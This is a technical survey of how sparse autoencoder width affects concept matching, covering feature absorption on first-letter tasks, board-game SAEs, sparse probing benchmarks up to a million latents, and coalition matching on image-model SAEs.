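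It is unclear how these results fit with the 94% agreement between random starts at width 3,072. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the decoder directions of a JumpReLU SAE were still close to their starting points after a tenth of training, when reconstruction was already nearly as good as it would get. If latents generally stayed that close to where they began, two SAEs with different starts would have almost none in common. Directions may move less in wide dictionaries than in narrow ones, because wide dictionaries more often have a usable random direction nearby. The directions may also keep moving later in training.

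Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high probing scores partly to dictionary size, because among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with any concept by chance. This agrees with the calculations above. However, they used only one width per language model, so they did not measure how the chance level changes as a dictionary widens.

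## Do wider dictionaries lose concepts when one latent must match alone?

Splitting and absorption should lower a single latent's score as a dictionary widens, while chance matches should raise it. The best-studied test case is the first letter of a word. A linear probe can predict the letter from the activations with few errors, and thousands of words start with each letter, any of which may get its own latent in a wide dictionary.

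Chanin and colleagues ran the original experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16k and 65k latents. Their prompt gave a few solved examples ("tartan" has the first letter T, "mirth" has M) and then asked for the first letter of a new word. They recorded the activations at that word and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words, holding out 20% for testing. For each probe, they graded the latent whose encoder direction was closest to it. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out from the rest. Picking the latent with a one-latent probe gave nearly the same results, so how the latent was chosen mattered little here.

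No SAE matched the probe's F1. The best SAEs had an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in later layers. The chosen latents tended to have high precision and low activation recall at low L0, and low precision and high activation recall at high L0. Rare letters such as Z scored best in the sparsest SAEs, while other letters scored best at an L0 of 30 to 50.

### Width at matched L0

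These trends concern sparsity, because Chanin and colleagues plot and discuss both precision and activation recall in terms of L0. Their clearest remark on F1 and width is in an appendix on editing the model's answers, where they note that the latents from the 16k SAEs are better classifiers than those from the 65k SAEs.

Zhang and colleagues provide numbers. They repeated the task on 36 SAEBench SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 168,964 vocabulary tokens that contain only English letters and sometimes a leading space. A probe on the activations identifies the first letter with an accuracy of 0.958. They chose latents by encoder cosine, as in the original study, and report these averages over the 26 letters for five of the SAEs:

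| | TopK 4k, L0 40 | TopK 65k, L0 40 | TopK 65k, L0 160 | TopK 65k, L0 640 | ReLU 65k, L0 187 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the chosen latent | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| F1 of the chosen latent | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a more specific latent fires | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

At an L0 of 40, widening the TopK dictionary from 4k to 65k lowers the mean F1 from 0.68 to 0.39. Precision rises, so the whole loss comes from activation recall. For a letter with these average scores, activation recall would fall from about 0.8 to about 0.26. In the 4k SAE, the chosen latent fires on at least half the tokens of an average of 1.0 letters, presumably its own in most cases. In the 65k SAE, that average is 0.3, so most of the chosen latents fire on less than half of their own letter's tokens.

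An L0 of 40 is a much smaller fraction of 65k latents than of 4k, but raising the 65k SAE's L0 to 640, which matches the 4k SAE's active fraction of about 1%, gives an F1 of only 0.19. At that L0, the latents are too broad, and each fires on at least half the tokens of 8.9 different letters on average. An L0 of 160 works better but recovers only part of the loss.

The narrow dictionary's latents are also imprecise letter detectors. In most of the SAEs, the most specific latent that covers a letter also fires on many tokens where that letter comes second or a little later. The one for B, for instance, fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a latent represents something like "the letter near the start". Part of the gain in precision from 4k to 65k may therefore come from latents no longer firing on these extra tokens.

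### Where the missing words go

Some of the missing words activate latents that a person would still recognise as letter detectors. For example, a 16k SAE at layer 0 has separate latents for lower-case "l" and capital "L". When Chanin and colleagues added the second latent to a probe, its F1 rose by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, no additional latent helped noticeably. A rule that accepts only one latent penalises the split for L, although both latents are easy to find and label. Such splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

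On the word "short", a different latent fires in place of the general "starts with S" latent. Its cosine similarity with the probe for S is only 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

To check that the language model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set the latents to zero one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its mean score for the other 25. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, and no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed only the part of the latent's direction that lies along the S probe and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared, so the model was getting the letter from that part.

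Their absorption rate counts such cases. For each letter they first collect the main latents, which are the best latent plus any that raises a probe's F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps a clean split like the one for L from counting as absorption. They then take the test words on which the linear probe is right but no main latent fires, and estimate the effect of zeroing each active latent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. Then

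$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words whose letter the probe identifies correctly}}.$$

Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect similar results with thresholds of 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 increase, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3 for the lead. The cosine threshold is a weak filter, because about one random direction in nine would pass it in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the zeroing test.

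The absorption rate is higher in the 65k SAEs than in the 16k SAEs, and higher at low L0. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but the affected letters varied widely between SAEs. The measure works only up to layer 17, because after that the model has already copied the spelling information to the position where it writes its answer, and zeroing a latent at the original word has little effect. The measure also misses words where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction, so they consider it an underestimate.

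Latents that absorb tokens from a first-letter latent often fire on tokens that start with other letters too, although the name "absorption" suggests that a child concept takes examples from its parent. In the 4k TopK SAE with an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues found that the latent for S misses 682 tokens that start with S. Of these, 306 are absorbed by a latent for the fragment "st", which also fires on "estanding". Across their SAEs, about half the tokens on which an absorbing latent fires begin with another letter. Many of these latents represent a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each accounts for only about 1% of the words that the main latent misses, so a matching rule would have to combine dozens of them to recover most of the letter's words.

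In TopK SAEs, the main latent usually responds to the words it misses, but too weakly to be selected. When only 20 latents can fire, its value before selection is positive on 85% to 96% of the words on which a more specific latent fires alone, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. Even when 80 or more can fire, its median rank on these words is between 500 and 2,900. A matching rule based on values before selection, like Gao and colleagues' rule, could therefore detect the letter on words where a rule based on firing would miss it.

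### A score for partial absorption

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the zeroing test with a calculation that works in every layer. It also covers main latents that fire weakly and groups of latents that absorb a direction together. Let $p$ be the unit direction of the probe for a letter, $a_i$ the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its unit decoder direction. Latent $i$ then contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to the letter. With $S_{\text{main}}$ for the main latents and $S_{\text{abs}}$ for the absorbing ones, the score for a word is

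$$A = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in S_{\text{main}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}.$$

The score is zero unless the probe identifies the letter and the main latents contribute less along $p$ than the original activation contains. The final figure is the average score over all test words that the probe gets right. SAEBench reports one minus this average, so higher is better.

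The toy model of absorption shows the difference between the two metrics. On one input that contained both the parent and the child feature, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. If the child's latent supplied the missing 0.78, the input would score 0.78 on the new metric. It would score zero on the original metric, because the parent's latent still fired.

The formula has settings for the minimum cosine of absorbing latents, their minimum contribution and their maximum number. The published values are −1, 0 and the size of the dictionary, which exclude nothing, so any active latent outside the main group that points even slightly towards the probe counts as absorbing. If 40 active latents pointed in random directions in Gemma 2 2B, their positive contributions would add up to about a third of one latent's activation. A score above zero therefore isn't always a sign of absorption.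 These chance contributions depend on how many latents are active, so they should not by themselves make scores rise or fall with width when L0 is the same.

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 4k, 16k and 65k latents on Gemma 2 2B, averaging over those with an L0 between 40 and 200. Absorption increased with width in all seven architectures, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k, 65k, 131k and 1M latents, from three layers each of the 2B and 9B models, and absorption was again worse at larger widths. Gemma Scope's widest SAEs trained on more text than its narrowest, so a lack of data is less likely to explain the increase there. Results on the much smaller Pythia-160M followed a different pattern. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model of that size represents spelling less robustly, which would make the probe a poorer reference.

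The two kinds of metric show the same effect of width but differ on which architecture absorbs most. In SAEBench, ReLU SAEs have the worst absorption scores. Zhang and colleagues examined ReLU and TopK SAEs from the same collection with a stricter criterion, which counts a word only if no main latent fires and another latent supplies at least 40% of the letter's direction. They found absorption rates of at most 7.8% for ReLU SAEs, compared with 22% to 32% for the 65k TopK SAEs at an L0 of 20 to 40. A likely reason is that ReLU latents often fire weakly where a TopK latent would fall outside the top k and not fire at all. The SAEBench score counts weak firing as partial absorption, but the stricter criterion ignores it.

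### From absorbed words to lost letters

More absorption does not necessarily mean fewer concepts found. A letter drops out of concept recall only when its F1 falls below the cut-off $\tau$. For a latent with precision $P$, staying above it requires an activation recall of at least

$$R \ge \frac{\tau P}{2P - \tau}.$$

The table gives this minimum for three levels of precision. The lower two levels are the average precisions of the 65k and 4k TopK SAEs at an L0 of 40.

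| Precision | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.88 | impossible |

A typical letter has activation recall near 0.8 in the 4k SAE and 0.26 in the 65k SAE. At a cut-off of 0.5, the letter has a match in the 4k SAE but not in the 65k SAE. At 0.7, neither SAE has a match, so widening changes nothing. At 0.4, the cut-off that *Tree SAE* (2026) uses for first letters, the 65k SAE falls just short, and a small change in either average would change the result.

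Individual letters vary around these averages, but the data still limit how high concept recall can be at the 0.7 threshold. Even a latent with perfect precision must fire on at least 54% of its letter's tokens to reach it. In the 65k TopK SAE with an L0 of 40, the latent closest to the probe fires on half or more of the letter's tokens for at most about eight of the 26 letters. So no more than about eight letters can count as found, unless another latent does better.

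A strict rule can hide the effect of width because almost no latents pass it in any dictionary, which leaves few matches for widening to remove. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a latent has both a precision and an activation recall of at least 0.7 for its letter. Across all 36 SAEs and 26 letters, only 5% of the SAE-letter pairs passed, even when they chose the latent with the best F1.

The effect of absorption also depends on how it is spread across letters. Suppose the latents for all 26 letters have perfect precision but miss 31% of the words overall because of absorption. If each letter loses the same share, every F1 falls to 0.82 and no letter is lost at a cut-off of 0.8. If eight letters lose all their words and the other 18 lose none, concept recall falls to 69% at every cut-off. Because the affected letters vary so much between SAEs, you can't tell from a published average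 absorption rate how many letters have been lost.

Absorption also explains only part of the fall in F1. In the 65k TopK SAE with an L0 of 40, a more specific latent fires alone on 35% of a letter's tokens. If these were the only misses, a latent with a precision of 0.80 would have an F1 of about 0.72, but the measured mean is 0.39. Another main latent fires on some of the remaining missed tokens, as with the two for L, and no latent for the letter fires on others. To see how finely the wide dictionary divides a letter, Zhang and colleagues took the tokens that the letter covers in the 4k SAE and counted the latents in the 65k SAE that have at least half of their tokens in that set. The median letter had 579 such latents, which together covered three quarters of the set.

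Across the SAEs tested, the absorption rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the share of a letter's tokens that the main latents miss, but 0.95 with the share that they miss and another latent takes over. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, for example, the main latents fire on only 9% to 70% of the letter's tokens, but no other latent takes over the rest. These SAEs would have low concept recall and little absorption.

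Some misses occur because the language model itself represents a token's first letter weakly, so no dictionary could be expected to recover it reliably. When a latent fires on nearly all the tokens for a letter, the ones it misses are mostly non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber". The linear probe classifies only 36% of these tokens correctly, compared with 97% of the tokens where the latent fires. The absorption metrics leave such tokens out because they count only words that the probe classifies correctly, but a plain F1 includes them.

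Absorption can also worsen while the F1 stays the same. If a latent that used to fire strongly now fires weakly, the SAEBench absorption score rises, but the latent still counts as a hit when the firing threshold is zero.

### Coverage rises on board games

Single-latent scores improved with width on chess and Othello. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents on two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Both models receive only lists of moves, but a linear probe can recover the pieces' positions almost perfectly from their activations.

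They report two scores. Coverage is the mean F1 of the best latent for each property, with no cut-off. Board reconstruction uses the looser rule that pools every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for a property. Karvonen and colleagues choose these latents on 1,000 games and use them to predict the board on another 1,000. The reconstruction score is the F1 between the predicted and the real board, averaged over positions, with empty squares left out. These are the best results for the positions of pieces:

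| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, trained language model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE, language model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents detect a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent has high precision for each piece but misses most boards with only one of them, so its F1 for either piece is low. Several such latents together can still detect most of the boards that contain a given piece.

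Coverage and board reconstruction were both higher with 8,192 latents than with 4,096. The difference was clearest for the standard ReLU design, where it was consistent across levels of sparsity. The usual measures of reconstruction quality and sparsity showed no difference between the two widths. The increase in board reconstruction is expected, since its matching rule pools every precise latent. The increase in coverage is more surprising, because coverage, like the first-letter F1, depends on one latent per property.

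The narrower board-game SAEs may have had few complete detectors to lose. A best F1 of about 0.5 leaves room for a new latent to fit a square better than any configuration latent did. The 4k TopK SAE, by contrast, already had fairly complete latents for most letters. The board-game comparison also only doubles the dictionary width, while the first-letter comparison multiplies it by 16, so a decline could still begin at greater widths.

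Chance may also contribute, because the wider SAE has twice as many latents to choose from for each maximum. Karvonen and colleagues report one random-weights baseline per game, not one per width, so their results cannot separate the effect of chance from that of learning. For some properties, the baseline is almost as high as the trained model's score. For example, coverage for whether the player to move can give check is 0.54 in the trained chess model and 0.52 in the random one. A latent that always fires would reach 0.52 if a check were available in 35% of positions. Board reconstruction separates the two models better on this property, at 0.27 against 0.03, because a latent that always fires fails the precision requirement.

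## What changes when a probe may read one latent or several?

A latent that fires on only a third of the words starting with S fails most F1 cut-offs. A k-sparse probe may still detect the letter, because it can combine that latent with others and learn its own decision threshold. Probing scores vary less with width than the first-letter F1 scores do. Either the wider autoencoders still represent the concepts, or probing is too insensitive to detect their loss.

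### Selecting, fitting and scoring

The experimenter first divides the labelled examples into a training set and a test set and runs each example through the language model and the SAE. This gives a value $a_{ji}$ for every example $j$ and latent $i$. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use 4,000 training and 1,000 test texts per task, cut each text to 128 tokens and average each latent's values over the tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses only the values at the last token of a prompt.

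The next step is to select latents. The usual method compares each latent's mean on the positive training examples $T_1$ with its mean on the negative ones $T_0$,

$$D_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} a_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} a_{ji}\right|,$$

and keeps the $k$ latents with the largest $D_i$. Because of the absolute value, these can include latents that are more active on the negative examples. The ranking favours latents that fire strongly and often. A very specific latent that fires on 1% of the positives barely moves the mean, even if its precision is perfect.

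The alternative is to fit a logistic regression to all $M$ latents at once, with a penalty on the size of the weights (an L1 penalty):

$$\min_{w,b}\; \text{log loss}(w,b) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} |w_i|.$$

The L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the experimenter keeps the $k$ latents with the largest remaining weights. The two methods can choose different groups of latents. If three latents all fire on French articles, the mean difference may select all three, although the second and third add almost nothing. The L1 penalty discourages such duplicates, so it tends to keep one of them and give the next weight to a latent that covers other texts. A probe based on mean differences can therefore underestimate what $k$ latents could do together. Karvonen and colleagues use mean differences anyway because they take little compute and because earlier work on individual neurons found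 the method comparable to more complex ones. Kantamneni and colleagues combine the two, choosing latents by mean difference and then fitting the classifier with an L1 penalty.

The last step is to fit a classifier to the selected latents and evaluate it on the test set. SAEBench reports accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The AUC doesn't depend on the classifier's threshold.

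### Why a probe forgives more than F1

A latent might fire on 30% of the tokens in French texts and, because of loan words and names, on 1% of the tokens in English ones. In an English text of 128 tokens, it would fire at least once 72% of the time. If any firing counts as a prediction of French, the latent's precision on a balanced set of texts is 0.58 and its F1 is 0.73. A one-latent probe on the averaged activations can put its threshold between the two rates and separate the languages almost perfectly.

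Averaging over tokens also hides splitting and absorption. A latent that fires on a random fifth of all animal words and on nothing else has an accuracy of at most 0.60 when the examples are single words, half of them animals. If each positive example is instead a text with 20 animal words of mixed kinds, the latent fails to fire in only about 1% of those texts and its accuracy is 0.99, although it still misses four fifths of animal words. Averaging doesn't hide the split when it follows the topics of the texts, for instance if one text is all about birds and the next all about fish. It also doesn't raise the accuracy of probes on the last token, since each example supplies only one set of activations.

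Balanced test sets also make the rule easier to satisfy, and they barely reflect the precision that wider dictionaries often gain. A latent that fires on 80% of positives and 5% of negatives has an accuracy of 0.875 when the classes are equal. In ordinary text, where perhaps one passage in a hundred contains the concept, the same latent would have a precision of 0.14 and an F1 of 0.24. If a more specific latent in a wider dictionary cuts the false positives to 0.5% and still fires on 80% of positives, the balanced accuracy rises only to 0.90, but the F1 in ordinary text rises to 0.70.

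### The first results on GPT-2

Gao and colleagues adapted the method from work on neurons and applied it to SAEs. They fit a probe to every latent separately and kept the lowest loss for each of 61 tasks. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with many combinations of width and L0, and found that more latents generally lowered the loss. Raising L0 helped at first, but at an L0 of 512, not far below the 768 dimensions of the activations, the latents fired so densely that the results got worse. TopK SAEs did better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than individual channels of the residual stream (single entries of the activation vector). On GPT-4, the probe loss kept falling as the SAE trained, although training used no labels.

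Under this rule, wider dictionaries look better, whereas the first-letter F1 fell with width. Part of the difference arises because the probe reads a latent's value before the activation function. That value is a weighted sum of the language model's activations, so a probe on it is a linear classifier whose direction is the latent's encoder row. The rule therefore measures whether any of the $M$ encoder rows would make a good linear probe, even if the corresponding latent rarely fires.

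A wider dictionary also has more chances of a lucky fit, but this effect is small for a loss. When the same examples serve for fitting and scoring, the best of $M$ useless latents lowers the average loss by roughly

$$\frac{\ln M}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples that is 0.010 for 16k latents and 0.014 for 1M, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing on a balanced task. The formula leaves out directions that carry some real information about the concept by accident, which are a larger concern.

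Gao and colleagues found the metric "quite noisy", even with 61 datasets, in a remark quoted by Karvonen and colleagues. They also list as a major limitation its reliance on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A dictionary that divides language differently from the people who wrote the labels would score poorly, even if it described the network accurately.

Leask and colleagues test width more cleanly, because their eight GPT-2 SAEs, from 768 to 98,304 latents, have similar L0 values. They probed each SAE on eight datasets, for concepts such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the language of a text, first with the single best latent and then with the best 50. They describe the relationship between width and single-latent accuracy as "complex and dataset dependent". No single width is best for all eight concepts, so an average over the datasets would depend on which ones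 the experimenter included. They trained one SAE per width, so some of the irregularity may come from variation between training runs.

Reading 50 latents is a very different test at the two ends of this range, because 50 latents make up 6.5% of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.05% of the widest. In both cases, they outnumber the latents active on a typical token. A probe that reads 50 latents can also detect a concept that none of them matches individually. Fifty random directions in 768 dimensions can combine into a direction whose cosine with any given concept is about $\sqrt{50/768}$, or 0.26. That is enough to classify 90% of new examples correctly for the strongly represented concept from the earlier chance calculation.

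### SAEBench's narrow range

Karvonen and colleagues ran the procedure at all three SAEBench widths, over L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. They report that the scores vary little across architectures, widths or sparsities. Probes on the latents of every SAE clearly beat a probe that reads the same number of residual-stream channels, which has an accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Their summary of the width results is that most architectures get worse with width on concept detection metrics, a group that contains both sparse probing and absorption. However, their evidence for this decline comes from absorption and an intervention test. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, the only sparse probing trend they list is that scores rise in later layers.

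One-latent probing also favours some SAEs that do badly on absorption. At 65k latents and an L0 above 200, ReLU SAEs have the best one-latent scores of any architecture, although they have the worst absorption scores. Averaging over tokens may explain part of this, since a latent that fires weakly or misses some words can still have a higher average on positive texts.

Raising $k$, the number of latents or components a probe may read, from one to five helps SAEs more than it helps principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The advantage of the 65k SAEs over principal components grows substantially as $k$ rises. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents.

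### Sweeps up to a million latents

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 harder yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. In a first test of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, they found width "relatively unimportant", but a larger L0 and a larger $k$ improved the probes.

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran the same 113 tasks on the layer 12 Gemma Scope SAEs for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. They read the last token and ranked latents by a normalised mean difference, which reduces the advantage of latents that fire strongly. The table gives mean accuracy for SAEs with an L0 of 19 to 22, for those with an L0 of 65 to 82, and for the SAE with the highest L0 at each width.

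| Width | L0 near 20, one latent | L0 near 20, five latents | L0 near 70, one latent | L0 near 70, five latents | Highest L0 | Highest L0, one latent | Highest L0, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.763 | 0.805 | 445 | 0.773 | 0.817 |
| 32k | 0.738 | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.799 | 360 | 0.775 | 0.814 |
| 65k | 0.736 | 0.774 | 0.765 | 0.799 | 297 | 0.779 | 0.818 |
| 131k | 0.728 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.791 | 264 | 0.781 | 0.814 |
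| 262k | 0.724 | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.791 | 243 | 0.773 | 0.812 |
| 524k | 0.713 | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.788 | 227 | 0.774 | 0.811 |
| 1M | 0.703 | 0.740 | 0.753 | 0.789 | 207 | 0.779 | 0.810 |

One-latent accuracy barely changes between widths of 16k and 65k at any L0, although the absorption scores of Gemma Scope SAEs already get worse over this range. Beyond 65k, accuracy declines steadily for the sparsest SAEs. At an L0 near 20, it falls by 0.031 between 16k and 1M, and AUC and F1 fall by about as much. At an L0 near 70, it falls by only 0.010. Accuracy does not decline for the densest SAEs, even though their L0 drops by more than half as width increases. The 16k SAE closest in L0 to the widest of these has an L0 of 176 and an accuracy of 0.768, so accuracy may even rise slightly with width at an L0 near 200.

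A five-latent probe does not recover most of the accuracy lost in wide dictionaries, which it should do if those dictionaries simply divided each concept among a handful of latents. At an L0 near 20, five-latent accuracy falls by 0.037, slightly more than one-latent accuracy. The concepts in these tasks may be spread over far more than five latents. Sparsity at the last token probably makes this worse. With 1M latents and an L0 of 19, the average latent fires on about one token in 55,000, so most latents never fire in a training set of a thousand prompts. The probe has to rely on the few latents general enough to fire often.

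Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, varied $k_{\text{probe}}$, the number of latents the probe reads, from 1 to 32. This is separate from $k$, the number of latents active during training. Their design applies a learned linear transformation before the dictionary and uses the same directions to detect latents and to reconstruct the activations. With 16k latents, it beat the available SAEs on the SAEBench tasks in every comparison at $k = 40$ and $k = 80$. On the 113 tasks, the improvement was marginal.

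The experiment was repeated with 32k latents. At both widths, SAEs trained with 320 active latents gave the best results on the 113 tasks, while the best training sparsity varied on SAEBench's tasks. This is weak evidence about the effect of width, because the widths differ by only a factor of two and the set of competing SAEs changed. The contrast between the task lists is more useful, because the same SAEs look clearly different on one list and nearly alike on the other. Finding little difference between SAEs may therefore reflect the choice of tasks.

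### Stable coverage or an insensitive test?

Vafaii and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, each on 50 million tokens, and the results rule out the idea that one-latent probing never responds to width. Their method, BeFOND, has no trained encoder. For each input it repeatedly updates its estimate of which latents are active, and latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. They compared it with two ordinary SAE designs and with another iterative method, called mean-field, on the same 113 tasks:

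| Method | One latent, 16k | One latent, 65k | One latent, 131k | One latent, 524k | Five latents, 16k | Five latents, 524k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.767 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| Matryoshka | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.810 | 0.813 |
| Mean-field | 0.761 | 0.757 | 0.754 | 0.751 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.812 | 0.817 |

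With one latent, the score rises by 0.018 for BeFOND and by 0.006 for each of the two ordinary SAEs, but falls by 0.010 for mean-field. Retraining with a new random start typically changes these scores by 0.002 to 0.004, so BeFOND's gain is well outside the noise, while the ordinary SAEs' gains are close to it. With five latents, BeFOND's gain shrinks to 0.005. A probe that reads several latents can make up for the lack of a good single detector, so its score also makes it harder to see when a dictionary gains one.

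The curves for the ordinary SAEs are nearly flat partly because Vafaii and colleagues report results at the L0 with the best one-latent accuracy for each width. For BatchTopK, this L0 rose from 400 at 16k to 800 at 524k. In the Gemma Scope results, the decline with width appears mainly at low L0, so choosing the best L0 for each width excludes the settings where a decline is most likely.

A small change in average accuracy can also hide a large change in concept recall. The fall of 0.031 at an L0 near 20 adds up to a total loss of 3.5 across the 113 tasks. That could happen if accuracy fell slightly on every task and no concept crossed a cut-off, or if twelve concepts fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and the others stayed where they were. If a wider dictionary loses its best latents for ten concepts and gains equally good ones for ten others, the mean doesn't change. Leask and colleagues found differences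 between datasets that make this a real possibility.

Tasks that score near the top or bottom of the scale add little information about the effect of width. A language that the narrowest dictionary already identifies perfectly cannot score any higher, and a task that no single latent can do stays near chance at every width. Averages in the 0.70s leave room to improve, but they may combine many tasks of these two kinds with a few whose scores can change. The choice of score also affects how much improvement is visible. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so the right answer is always available. Linear probes trained on those activations have a mean AUC of 0.9999 and a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE has an F1 of about 0.88. The AUC leaves almost no room to show an improvement, but the F1 still clearly separates the SAE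 from the supervised probes.

Most of SAEBench's concepts are common and broad, and many words in a text indicate them. A French text contains articles, pronouns and verb endings, and a latent for any of these would identify the language after averaging. Splitting "French" into more specific latents therefore lowers a one-latent probe's accuracy very little. Karvonen and colleagues found that a linear probe on all the activations of Pythia-1B is right 94% of the time on these tasks, and 84% of the time when the model's weights are random. A random network has learned nothing about professions or sentiment, but its activations still depend on which words are present, so much of the information the probe needs is in the words themselves.

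SAEs trained on that random network did much worse than those trained on the real one, and scored about the same as individual residual-stream channels or lower. So a good one-latent score requires more than the presence of words somewhere in the activations. But a linear change to the activations can raise the channel baseline without any SAE. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues projected the activations of Gemma 2 2B onto the directions that most affect the model's final layer. Probes that read a few channels of the projected activations did better on SAEBench's tasks than probes on the original ones.

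Reading more latents brings in some that are unrelated to the concept. In an example from Kantamneni and colleagues, the task is to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Among the eight latents with the largest mean difference, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects and materials from scientific experiments. When probes trained on English were tested on prompts in another language, a probe on the single latent that a language model judged most relevant had an AUC 0.024 higher than the probe on all eight. The additional latents fitted the training examples without representing living rooms, and testing on more English sentences would have made them look useful.

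The chance level also rises faster with width when the probe reads several latents. In the earlier chance calculation for Gemma 2 2B, the accuracy of the best random direction rose by about three percentage points from 16k to 1M latents. The five best random directions combined have a cosine with the concept of about 0.18 at 16k, which gives an accuracy of about 81%, and about 0.22 at 1M, which gives about 87%. These figures assume that the probe reads values before the activation function and weights them well, so real chance levels should be lower. Still, if a five-latent score stays at 0.80 from 16k to 1M latents, the learned part of the match could have shrunk while the chance part grew.

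## What happens when several rules score the same dictionaries?

The results on first letters, board games and probing come from different models, concept lists and SAEs, so the matching rule is only one possible reason they disagree about width. Klotz and colleagues varied both the rule and the width. They scored the same dictionaries with one latent per concept and with coalitions of up to three latents, then tested the matched latents on edited photographs.

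Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs to reconstruct the single vector that each of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, produces for a photograph. CLIP was trained to pair photographs with captions, and DINOv2 was trained on photographs alone. The concepts come from two photograph collections. CUB, the source of the 312 bird attributes, has 11,788 pictures, and COCO has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. For each combination of model and collection, they trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs at six widths from 128 to 4,096. In the first three designs, an average of $K = 32$ latents fire per photograph, which is also the average number of attributes per CUB photograph. In the JumpReLU SAEs, the average number of latents that fire (L0) can change with width.

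The two narrowest dictionaries have fewer latents than CUB has attributes. They can still match the whole list because one latent may match several attributes. For example, "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" could all share a latent for yellow. The matching score is the mean F1 over the list, not concept recall.

### Building a coalition step by step

The coalition algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), uses only whether each latent fires, and ignores how strongly. Suppose there are 20 photographs, of which numbers 1 to 10 show a bird with a red belly, and four candidate latents:

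| Latent | Red bellies on which it fires | False alarms | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| B | 1 to 5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 6 to 9 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

F0.5 belongs to a family of scores that includes F1. With $TP$ for correct firings, $FN$ for missed positives and $FP$ for false alarms,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}.$$

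A missed positive counts as much as a false alarm at $\beta = 1$, but only a quarter as much at $\beta = 0.5$. At the lower setting, a precise latent that misses some positives can therefore beat a broad one whose false alarms would remain after an OR with other latents.

In each round, the algorithm picks the latent that best fits the positives not yet covered. If adding this latent raises the coalition's F1 against the original labels, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, the algorithm stops.

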